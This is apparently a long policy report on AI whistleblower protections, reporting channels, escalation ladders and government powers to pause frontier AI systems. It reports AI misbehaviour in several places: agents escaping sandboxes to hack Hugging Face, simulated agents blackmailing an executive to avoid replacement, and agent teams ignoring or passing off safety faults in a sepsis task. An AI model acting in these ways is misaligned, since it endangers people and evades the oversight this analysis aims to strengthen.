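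### The case for covering fewer people

An earlier version of California's SB 53 protected any employee who reported a "critical risk", according to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature. The bill that passed protected only covered employees when they reported dangers that broke no law. A critic quoted in San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* had wanted "fairly broad and fairly standard" provisions and objected to the result.

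The best argument for the narrower rule is that the people who assess catastrophic risks are the most likely to report them accurately. An employee in another department might misunderstand a test result or pass on a rumour. If many did so, an Attorney General's office with few AI specialists could spend months on weak reports and miss a serious one. Narrow coverage also gives fewer people legal protection for taking sensitive technical details outside the company.

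This justifies requiring some knowledge of the risk, but not employment by the developer. Developers often hire contractors to attack their models and evaluate their safety, so California's rule excludes some of the best-informed people. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly shows how to include them, by defining employees to include contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who help assess or manage the risk of critical harm. The definition would need only one more phrase to cover outside evaluators.

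Whether a report stays secret depends more on who receives it than on who sends it. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from the state's public records law, and officials must strongly consider trade secrets and security before sharing those reports with other parts of government. The same rules could apply to contractors' reports. Any employee can already report a breach of SB 53, and that report may reveal as much about a model as a report of a danger would.

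Cost is a weaker objection, at least for the companies. If a developer opened its internal channel to all 6,000 employees instead of 300 covered ones, and one person in 100 reported something each year, the number of reports would rise from 3 to 60 a year. At two days each, examining them would take about half of one person's working year. The San Francisco Public Press reports that some safety organisations, including a few that AI companies fund, have warned that too much mandatory transparency could put leading developers at a competitive disadvantage. That concern applies more to published documents than to confidential reports.

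The burden on the state is harder to estimate. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish a yearly summary of the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed, with names and secrets removed. A large number of unfounded reports would support keeping the rule narrow. Very few reports could mean either that little is wrong or that few people trust the protection. The summary also will not include anything that contractors and evaluators decided not to report.

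## Getting concerns reported and acted on

An employee who knows about a fault may stay silent even with legal protection and a safe channel for reporting it. She may fear the consequences, doubt that anyone will act, or assume that a colleague has already reported it. Each reason needs a different remedy, so an operator whose hotline receives no reports has to find out which one applies.

### Why people stay silent

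In *Organizational Silence* (2000), Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued that silence can spread through a whole organisation. Managers who dislike bad news discourage it, often without noticing, and staff who compare experiences conclude that speaking up is risky and pointless. The paper was theoretical, but three years later Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, and 85 per cent remembered an important issue they had not felt able to raise with a boss. The most common reason they gave was fear of being seen as complainers or troublemakers. A law against retaliation can't help much with that fear, because it can't control a manager's opinion of an employee.

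Amy Edmondson (1999) studied *psychological safety* in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*. She defined it as a shared belief that people on a team can take risks such as admitting a mistake or asking an awkward question. She measured it in 51 teams at a manufacturing company by asking members how far they agreed with statements about their team, including one about whether it held mistakes against people. Teams with higher scores discussed errors and sought feedback more often, and they tended to perform better.

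Managers seem to have a good deal of influence on whether employees speak up. *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice* (Detert and Burris, 2007) reports a survey of 3,149 employees and 223 managers at a restaurant chain. Staff made more suggestions when they thought their manager was open to hearing them, largely because they then felt safer. Detert and Edmondson later found that employees also follow unwritten rules, such as never going over the boss's head and never raising a problem without solid data. The second rule could be harmful at a frontier developer, where the first evidence of a danger is often one strange test result. These studies mostly concern everyday suggestions, and surveys of this kind can't prove that openness causes people to speak. Still, people who hesitate to make everyday suggestions probably wouldn't find it easier to criticise a product launch.

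Even people who feel safe reporting a concern may stay silent if they believe someone else will report it. In a 1968 experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom from separate rooms, then played them what sounded like another participant having a seizure. Before the seizure ended, 85 per cent of those who thought they were the only listener sought help, compared with 31 per cent of those who thought four others were listening. Psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility*. If 200 engineers can see a worrying result on a shared dashboard, each may reasonably assume that someone else has reported it. An operator can counter this by naming one person who must report such results, and by telling staff to report them even when they think someone else has.

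### What 30 whistleblowers did

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied 30 cases drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. For each case, Beri and Baker used interviews and news reports to answer 58 questions about the person, the wrongdoing and what happened next.

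At least 57 per cent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and the figure rises to 67 per cent if cases with unclear evidence are included. Employers unjustly dismissed 20 to 30 per cent, and four people received death threats. Reporting harmed the careers of about half, though it helped a few.

Half of the first reports went to someone outside the organisation, compared with at least 83 per cent of the last ones. So at least ten of the 15 people who first told their employer later told an outsider. At least two-thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. In 80 per cent of cases the wrongdoing was continuing rather than a single event, and it typically lasted about three years where its end date is known.

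| Deterrent | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation | 43 to 83 per cent |
| Little trust that anyone would act | 40 to 83 per cent |
| Social cost, such as colleagues' disapproval | 47 to 77 per cent |

The ranges overlap too much to rank the three deterrents. All 30 people also overcame them, so researchers would need to compare these cases with employees who knew and said nothing to learn which deterrent keeps people silent. Those employees rarely appear in the news.

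Beri and Baker acknowledge this, and also that their sample of 30 is small and their lists favour famous cases. Only 13 per cent of the whistleblowers sought anonymity, probably because cases with a named whistleblower are more likely to become famous. The same bias may inflate the figures for retaliation and external reports, since a case usually gets no publicity when a manager listens to the warning and fixes the fault. The 57 to 67 per cent is therefore a poor estimate of the risk to an ordinary employee who reports a problem to her supervisor. But the shift from internal to external reports also appears in a larger study they cite, which did not select for fame.

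### When more reports are a good sign

A rise in internal reports can mean that staff have become more willing to report problems, though a manager may take it as a sign that the organisation is getting worse. In an earlier study of drug errors in eight hospital units, Edmondson expected well-led teams to make fewer errors, but their recorded rates were higher. The most likely explanation was that nurses in those units felt able to admit mistakes that nurses elsewhere hid. Eight units are too few to prove this, but the finding led her to the larger study of manufacturing teams.

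*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, 2020) analyzes more than a million internal reports from a company that runs hotlines for other firms. Firms whose staff used the hotline more later faced fewer lawsuits and paid smaller settlements. Hotline use may not fully explain this, since good managers could both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits. Many hotline reports also concern personnel matters such as harassment, so the result may not apply to technical hazards. Still, the result makes it hard to treat a low number of reports as evidence that all is well.

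Suppose two developers each have 50 serious faults that at least one employee knows about. Staff at the first report 40 of them, and staff at the second report 5. An outsider comparing only the number of reports would think the second developer was safer, although 45 of its faults remain unreported.

An operator can estimate how often concerns go unreported or ignored by examining faults discovered in other ways. Whenever an auditor, an outside evaluator or an accident reveals a serious problem, the operator asks whether any employee already knew, whether that person reported it, and what happened to the report. If staff knew about eight of the last ten faults and reported only two, people are staying silent. If they reported all eight and the operator fixed none, the reporting channel works but managers are failing to act. The people asking should promise not to punish anyone for having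 kept quiet, or employees will deny that they knew.

Response times are also easy to test. With the board's knowledge, someone can submit a realistic but harmless concern and time how long it takes to reach a person able to fix it. The test should continue until somebody makes a decision and explains it to the reporter. Colleen Taylor's warnings about Robodebt reached the head of the department, so a test of delivery alone would have counted them as a success. Explaining decisions is also probably the easiest way to counter the belief that reporting is futile. If an engineer learns that her colleagues checked her concern and found a safeguard she had overlooked, she has a reason to report the next one.

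### Paying people to report

Rewards can partly make up for what people lose by speaking up. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) studied lawsuits under the False Claims Act, an American law that lets people sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keep a share of the money. Whistleblowers filed more lawsuits where the financial incentives were stronger. The government also investigated those cases for longer and joined a larger share of them, and a larger share ended in settlements. This suggests that the money did not mainly attract frivolous claims, which should have lowered those shares.

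Beri and Baker cite a review of experiments that also found that rewards make people more likely to report. The evidence conflicts on whether money crowds out moral motives, which were present in at least 87 per cent of the 30 cases. False reports are a more practical worry, but Beri and Baker reply that these do little harm if investigators reject them, since a company has less reason to obey the law only when it expects to be punished whether or not it obeys.

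That reply holds only if there are enough investigators. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and paid awards to 47 people. Critics have estimated that 30 to 50 employees sift the tips, which would mean about 500 or more a year for each of them. An AI regulator that offered large rewards without hiring people who understand models could overlook its best reports. Staff would soon notice, and those no longer afraid to report would see little point in doing so.

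### How pilots report mistakes without being punished

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood an instruction about how low they could fly. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly survived. Their airline warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines.

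The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American pilots, then set up a scheme for reporting such mistakes. Few pilots wanted to confess to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA handed the job to NASA, which knows about aviation and has no power to punish pilots. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million reports.

A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends NASA a report with a name and telephone number, so the analysts can call with questions. The analysts then cut off the part of the form that identifies the reporter and return it as a dated receipt. NASA puts the rest in a public database without names, and alerts the FAA and others to urgent hazards. The FAA has agreed not to use the reports to punish anyone. If it learns of the mistake from another source, it can still record a violation, but it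 waives the penalty for a pilot who reported within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately and has had no violation in the past five years. These protections do not cover crimes or accidents, and NASA passes those reports on with the names attached.

NASA's scheme keeps the reporter's identity long enough for follow-up questions, which are often impossible with a fully anonymous hotline. It also gives people a selfish reason to report. The reports can't show how common a hazard is, because some pilots report more readily than others. NASA also cannot order anybody to fix anything.

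AI developers could use a similar system for near misses, such as an engineer giving an agent the wrong permissions or forgetting to switch on a monitor. An outside body would collect reports from several companies, remove the names, and warn all of the companies when one found a fault. This arrangement works less well for concerns about leadership. A researcher who thinks her company is about to release a dangerous model has made no mistake, and the people she is reporting can usually guess who she is, so she needs protection from retaliation more than immunity.

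### What staff at AI companies expect

There is little good evidence on whether employees of frontier developers trust their reporting channels. *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, by Ganz and Koch, cites a survey of these employees by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders. Every respondent was "Not Confident At All" or "Not Very Confident" that the government would understand and act on their concerns.

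Ganz and Koch do not give the number of respondents, so "100 per cent" could mean six people or 600. Koch founded AIWI, and employees who answer a whistleblowing group's survey are probably more worried than their colleagues. The result suggests only that some insiders expect a report to the government to be futile. California could change their minds by employing people who can test a technical claim, and Ganz and Koch report that its Attorney General has said the office is hiring an AI expert. AIWI has also invited staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to take an anonymous survey and plans to publish the findings. AIWI should also publish how many people answered from each company, if it can do so without exposing anyone.

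According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, one company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign that asked the company's employees whether they wanted internal whistleblower channels.

### Disputed dismissals at OpenAI and xAI

Employees also judge a reporting channel by what happens to colleagues who speak up, and several such cases at AI companies have been confusing.

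On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three people who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's inquiry into the attack, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) reported that the alleged violations included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates models.

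The three replied a week later with an open letter and separate posts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI said it fired him over how he communicated with METR, which was his job, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. Balesni wrote that the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing its intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting, and that the IT department had not removed it when she asked. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, all three also denied leaking to a news site concerns about whether OpenAI could monitor its Astra model. They warned that abrupt dismissals were making their former colleagues afraid to speak.

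OpenAI denied punishing anyone for raising concerns. It said that its investigation had been thorough, as CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reported, and that it agreed with the letter's recommendations on outside evaluators and open discussion. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company also said that each of the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their dealings with METR, an outside evaluator. But when it described a pattern of misconduct to Forlini, it did not link the dismissals to METR, so it is unclear how much those dealings mattered.

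OpenAI has not disclosed what information the three shared, with whom, or which rules they broke. METR declined to comment. The most useful evidence would be whether OpenAI has also dismissed people who handled information in the same way but had not criticised the company, and that is unknown too. All three had posted about AI risk for weeks, and in September Korbak wrote publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI does and very happy that he was allowed to say so. That suggests the company tolerated criticism, at least for a while. But if a company wanted to discourage close work with outside evaluators, the person who dealt with METR would be about the most effective person to dismiss. The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end METR's access, but in November the company included METR in its pilot of embedded assessments.

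An earlier case at OpenAI is just as hard to judge. In January 2026 the company dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch, according to Sayidali and colleagues. She had opposed a plan to allow pornographic content on ChatGPT. OpenAI said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee, CNN (2026) reported. She called the allegation "absolutely false", and OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

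Devin Kim, an engineer who had risen to a leading position at Elon Musk's AI company xAI, was dismissed in September 2025. In June 2026 he sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in California. *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports Kim's claims that Musk expected proper safety testing, but that Kim's supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected it and dismissed him shortly before he was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders. Kim also says he warned that neglecting safety virtually guaranteed that xAI would break the law. That wording matters because most whistleblower laws require a breach of the law. Neither company had responded when the report appeared, so only Kim's side is public. A trial could force both sides to produce documents and witnesses.

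When an employee who raised a safety concern is dismissed, her colleagues can't tell whether she lost her job for speaking up or for breaking a rule. If they assume it was retaliation, they will keep their own concerns to themselves, even if the operator acted properly. An operator can reduce this risk by having an independent reviewer examine the case before it dismisses anyone who has recently raised a safety concern. The reviewer would check whether others had received the same punishment for the same conduct, and the employee would get the reasons in writing. This delays some justified dismissals, but the operator can suspend the person's access to sensitive systems in the meantime.

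### AI agents that could raise concerns

AI agents now do much of the work of writing and testing software, so an agent may be the first to notice a fault. Diffusion of responsibility can apparently keep agents from reporting what they notice, even though they have no careers to lose and the obvious human reasons for silence should not apply to them. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents running on the same model.

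In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The researchers asked for software that caught at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The agents couldn't meet both targets, so they had to choose between saving lives and staying within budget. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating 27 of them while discharging everyone else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

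In one setup, a single agent did the whole job. In the basic team, a manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, the team's software detected 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's did, missing about 16 more patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but one and five points for the two weaker models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. An operator therefore can't predict how a team will behave from the model's capability or from its results on another task.

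In the transcripts, agents in teams ran the finished software on real data less often than single agents did, so they less often discovered that it would miss patients. When they did, they were more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or leave it to another agent. In the sepsis task, these differences in testing, discovering and fixing statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap between teams and single agents. That figure is less reliable than it looks, because another Claude model labelled the behaviour and already knew each run's outcome, although it had to support its labels with quotations. In the news task, the link between these differences and the gap was clear for only one model.

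Srinivasan and colleagues then tried the remedies that a human manager might. In the sepsis task, none of these reliably closed the gap:

- a group chat, although it helped somewhat with the two most capable models
- review of each agent's work by other agents or the manager, even with instructions to look for safety problems
- making every agent personally responsible for the safety of the whole system
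- requiring any agent that met a safety concern to escalate it to the manager

The last result is the most relevant to anyone building a reporting channel. A likely reason for it is that the rule applied only after an agent had noticed a problem, and many teams never ran the test that would have revealed one.

The best remedy was to have the manager write a document setting out what safety required of the whole system, and to make one programmer the safety lead, who checked the finished software and could change any part of it. This brought sepsis teams back to the level of single agents on every model, and it worked on all but one model in the news task. The safety lead alone was less consistent, and the document alone helped modestly by making agents more cautious. In a third task, writing consulting proposals, an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command raised the ethics scores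 of teams running on Opus 4.1 above the single agent's.

The study is limited because all the models came from Anthropic, which also employs two of the researchers, and because the tasks forced an unusually stark choice. A safety lead with power over every file could also do serious damage if it were wrong. It is often sensible for an agent to keep to its own task, and Srinivasan and colleagues note that agents acting beyond their instructions can also cause harm. Giving one agent a duty to test and report, while a person approves major changes, might keep most of the benefit.

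Agents may also have their own conflicts of interest. *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment* (Gomez, 2025) tests whether methods companies use to stop employees from harming them also work on AI agents. In the simulation, an agent working as an email assistant learned that the company planned to replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Without any precautions, the models tested resorted to blackmail in more than a third of runs. The rate fell to around one in a hundred when the agent could instead raise its concern through an externally run channel that promised a pause and an independent review. The scenario was artificial and the models date from 2025, but the result suggests that a legitimate way to object can prevent some misconduct as well as reveal it.

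A channel for agents to report concerns needs people to read the reports. If an operator's agents complete 10,000 tasks a day and raise a false alarm in 1 per cent of them, checking the 100 false reports at 15 minutes each would take 25 hours a day. That is more than four people could do if each can concentrate for six hours. Another model could sort the reports first, but it might make the same mistakes as the agents, so people should also read a random sample of the reports it rejects. Reviewers should check an agent's account against records the agent could not alter, since it may have misread the situation or described its own role too favourably.

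## Escalating to someone with power to pause the system

On 27 June 2026, OpenAI staff traced suspicious activity to AI agents that were taking a test of their hacking ability, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". A team had noticed agents in separate sandboxes messaging each other as early as May, but had not understood what it meant. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and the agents went on to break into Hugging Face. This timeline comes from Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of advocates who monitor OpenAI's restructuring.

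People at OpenAI had evidence of the problem, and someone considered stopping the test. In September, outsiders still did not know whether the board-level safety committee had heard about either before the attack. An escalation procedure sets out in advance who must be told about such a decision, how soon, and who can overrule it.

### Four rungs, with deadlines

Charnock and colleagues describe four ways to handle a serious finding by embedded evaluators. The developer can operate without a formal procedure, so the response depends on its goodwill. It can make a senior employee, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, accountable for the response, but that person may want to play down bad news or may lack influence over the chief executive. Evaluators can take unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body, which helps only if that body is independent and can compel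 action. In exceptional cases, evaluators can send a largely unredacted report to a government body, but developers may be less willing to invite evaluators who can do that.

Charnock and colleagues recommend combining the last three into an escalation ladder. They do not examine what should trigger each step, and they set no deadlines, so an operator has to add both. The table shows an example that starts with the manager responsible for the system. Employees could use it as well as evaluators.

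| Who must answer | Urgent deadline | Ordinary deadline | What they receive | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible manager | 1 hour | 1 day | The original report and the data behind it | The concern goes to the safety officer |
| Senior safety officer | 4 hours | 3 days | The same file, with the manager's written answer | Staff restrict the system if the concern is urgent, and the board takes over |
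| Board or oversight body | 24 hours | 7 days | The same file, with an independent reviewer's opinion | Staff pause the system until the board answers |
| Government body | Set by law or agreed beforehand | Set by law or agreed beforehand | The full file, minus details that would help an attacker | The board's decision stands, and the evaluator discloses that it raised a concern |

An urgent concern would reach the board within five hours and get an answer within 29 hours. An ordinary one could take 11 days, so a concern counts as urgent if serious harm could happen within that time. A concern also has to go to the next level when the person who raised it disagrees with the answer. Otherwise the first manager could close it with a quick "not required".

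Each person who handles a report should add comments to the original and pass on the whole file. If managers send summaries instead, the board learns about the problem from the people whose judgement is in question. If the concern is about the reporter's own manager, the report should go first to that manager's superior.

### Advice, a veto and a duty to stop

An adviser can recommend a pause, but the system keeps running unless someone else agrees. A person with a veto can stop it alone if she hears about the problem in time and decides to act. If the operator needs her approval before it can proceed, she can block it without doing anything. An operator with a duty to stop must pause the system once a stated condition occurs, even if everyone in charge would rather continue.

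OpenAI (2025) described a Safety Advisory Group of staff, which makes recommendations to the company's leaders, and a Safety and Security Committee of directors, which can delay a release until its concerns are resolved.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from other high-risk industries. Most policies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0 per cent, while Anthropic scored 75 per cent. These scores measure only what companies wrote down, so a company may have a capable safety officer whom its policy doesn't mention. But an employee with an urgent concern needs written guidance on whom to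 call.

### Letting workers stop first

At Toyota's car plants, a worker who notices a defect pulls a cord beside the assembly line. The worker doesn't have to prove anything first. A team leader comes over, and if the two can't fix the problem before the car reaches the end of the work station, the line stops. According to an often-repeated press comparison from the 2000s, workers pulled the cord about 2,000 times a week at Toyota's Kentucky plant and twice a week at a Ford plant in Michigan that had a similar cord. The figures are old and the plants differed, but they suggest that installing a cord does little if workers expect trouble for pulling it.

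Offshore drilling has a similar rule, called *stop-work authority*. US regulations require offshore operators to let anyone on a rig halt work that poses an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal. The companies on the Deepwater Horizon already had such policies in April 2010, when the rig exploded and killed 11 people. Federal investigators listed the crew's failure to stop work despite several warnings as a contributing cause.

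Stop-work authority suits AI developers best where stopping does little harm. If a test uses 1,000 chips that cost $3 an hour each, an engineer who halts it for eight hours wastes $24,000, and the company can run the test again. Switching off a model that hospitals rely on could hurt patients. A sensible rule would therefore let any engineer halt an internal test or an agent's task, but allow only a senior officer to withdraw a public service.

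### NASA's independent technical authority

When the space shuttle Columbia launched on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit its left wing. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not get any. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, found organisational causes for the accident as well as the foam. The managers responsible for the shuttle's schedule and budget could also waive its technical requirements, and safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for money. Engineers worried about the foam had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to show that it was safe. The board recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the requirements and have the sole power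 to waive them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

NASA gave this role to its chief engineer, and the arrangement was tested in June 2006. At the review before a launch of the shuttle Discovery, the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, opposed flying because foam could still come off part of the fuel tank. Michael Griffin, who ran NASA, overruled them, reasoning that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery launched on 4 July and returned safely, though that doesn't prove Griffin was right.

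The objection was therefore only advice once it reached the top of NASA. Still, Griffin had to overrule two named officials and explain his decision publicly, whereas the managers in 2003 turned down the engineers with little scrutiny. An AI developer that lets its chief executive overrule the safety officer could at least require the same openness, by having the chief executive put the reasons in writing and send a copy to the board.

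### Inspectors and dissenters in nuclear power

If equipment required by an American nuclear plant's licence breaks, the operator must repair it within a set time or shut down the reactor. For a broken emergency generator, the limit is often 72 hours. Resident inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) check compliance. They can't close a plant themselves, but they report to the commission, which can.

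The NRC used this power in March 1987, when it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room operators had slept on duty. The plant stayed closed for about two years. In 2001, NRC staff drafted an order to close the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio by the end of the year so that inspectors could look for cracks, but the agency let the owner keep running it until mid-February. In March 2002, workers found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining. The agency's inspector general concluded that a wish to limit the owner's costs had strongly influenced the delay.

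An employee of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) who thinks the agency has made a mistake can file a *differing professional opinion*. A panel examines the argument, and one of its members comes from a list the employee proposes. A senior manager then decides in writing, and the employee can appeal. In 2013 Michael Peck, a former senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the process to argue that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that it could withstand an earthquake on a nearby fault. The NRC rejected his opinion and then his appeal in 2014, and the plant kept running throughout.

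Unlike Colleen Taylor, who warned about Robodebt, Peck received a reasoned answer from people who had to engage with his argument. But the process took over a year, and a frontier developer could release several models in that time. The developer would therefore need to combine a dissent process with a restriction that applies while the panel considers the dissent.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

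In October 2025 OpenAI turned its main business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, under the control of the original nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware attached conditions before agreeing not to object. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the Safety and Security Committee these powers and protections:

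- It belongs to the nonprofit, and a contract gives it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- It can halt a release even when the model is within the company's own risk thresholds.
- Its chair may not be a director of the company, but can attend the company's board meetings and receives what its directors receive.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.

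The nonprofit must also notify the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority, and disputes go to a court in San Francisco. On paper, the committee's authority is much stronger than the Safety Advisory Group's power to recommend.

The scope of the approval right is less clear. The contract is not public, and Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not explained which decisions count as safety and security. The memorandum expressly mentions halting releases, but the Hugging Face attack came from an internal test. Outsiders can't tell whether the committee had to approve that test or could have ended it.

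The committee has used its power. Zico Kolter, its chair, testified in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model and had caused other delays by asking for more data. He said nobody had pushed back. He did not give enough detail for the public to judge how serious the problems were or how long the delays lasted.

Its capacity is a bigger worry. All its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has its own staff. Apart from Kolter, everyone on the nonprofit's board in September also sat on the company's board, so they had to weigh commercial interests in one meeting and disregard them in another. Under terms in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the nonprofit must, within a year of the restructuring,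 have at least two directors, including Kolter, who are not on the company's board. OpenAI had not named the second by September, ahead of a deadline in late October.

### Anthropic's trust and its weaker promise to pause

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has less direct power over a release. Terms the company published in 2023 let the trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic, elect a majority of its directors. The trustees could replace directors who ignored a danger, but the terms gave them no vote on individual models, and a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without their consent. Charnock and colleagues suggest taking unresolved concerns to the trust, but an evaluator who did so would still be relying on the trustees to persuade the board.

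Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to pause training or hold back a model if its safeguards were not good enough for the model's capabilities. In February 2026 the company dropped the promise to do this regardless of what competitors did. Time magazine reported that Anthropic would now delay development if it both considered itself the leader in AI and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. The company also promised regular public reports on risk.

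Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that stopping would not help anyone if competitors kept going. If only the careful companies pause, their less careful competitors end up with the most advanced models. Chris Painter of METR worried that without fixed limits, the danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

Kaplan's argument is stronger against a year-long pause than a week-long one. A developer can stop an internal run for several days to investigate an alert without losing its position to competitors. The new condition also lets Anthropic decide whether it is in the lead. The condition would not apply to a company in second place, however dangerous its model was. Employees who want a pause could previously point to a broken promise, but now they have to persuade the company on a question of strategy.

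No oversight body at either company appears to have publicly blocked a release. The closest example comes from Kolter's testimony, given in court months or more after the event. OpenAI's management did pause some training and testing in August 2026, when its Astra model approached the company's "critical" level for hacking ability, and restarted its largest training run on 28 August. To help outsiders trust its veto, a committee could publish the number of times it used that power each year, and name the model and the reason once the danger had passed.

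### What governments can stop

European Union law provides the clearest powers to pause an AI system. Article 14 of the AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can ignore an output or halt the system safely, with a stop button or something similar. The delay to the rules for Annex III systems also applies to this duty.

Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, a national authority that finds a risky system in breach can order its operator to fix, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the operator does nothing, the authority can ban or restrict the system in its own country, and other countries and the Commission have three months to object. EU law normally gives companies at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts, unless the matter is too urgent to wait.

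Article 93 covers general-purpose models, including those of frontier developers. The Commission can ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It may negotiate with the developer first, and can make the developer's promises binding. Although the article uses the word "request", a developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

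California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But according to the Institute for Law & AI, the office has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. The law's designers mainly wanted information. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as a way to generate evidence for future policy.

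The Attorney General can seek fines when a developer breaks the law, but outsiders may not learn whether the office is investigating. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety plan, and therefore SB 53, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that the Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

### The June 2026 export controls

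The US government forced the most dramatic withdrawal so far by using a law meant for other purposes. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

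The two sides disagreed about the danger. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details and that officials had described only a narrow way around Fable's safeguards. The company said it had seen the method used to find a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find. David Sacks, the White House's former lead adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had demonstrated a serious weakness and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a report that Amazon's chief executive had taken his concerns to the White House.

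About two weeks later, the department let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, according to Tech Policy Press. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to strengthen its safeguards and cooperate more closely with the government, MeriTalk reported. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), ending a stop that had taken hours to put in place and lasted 19 days.

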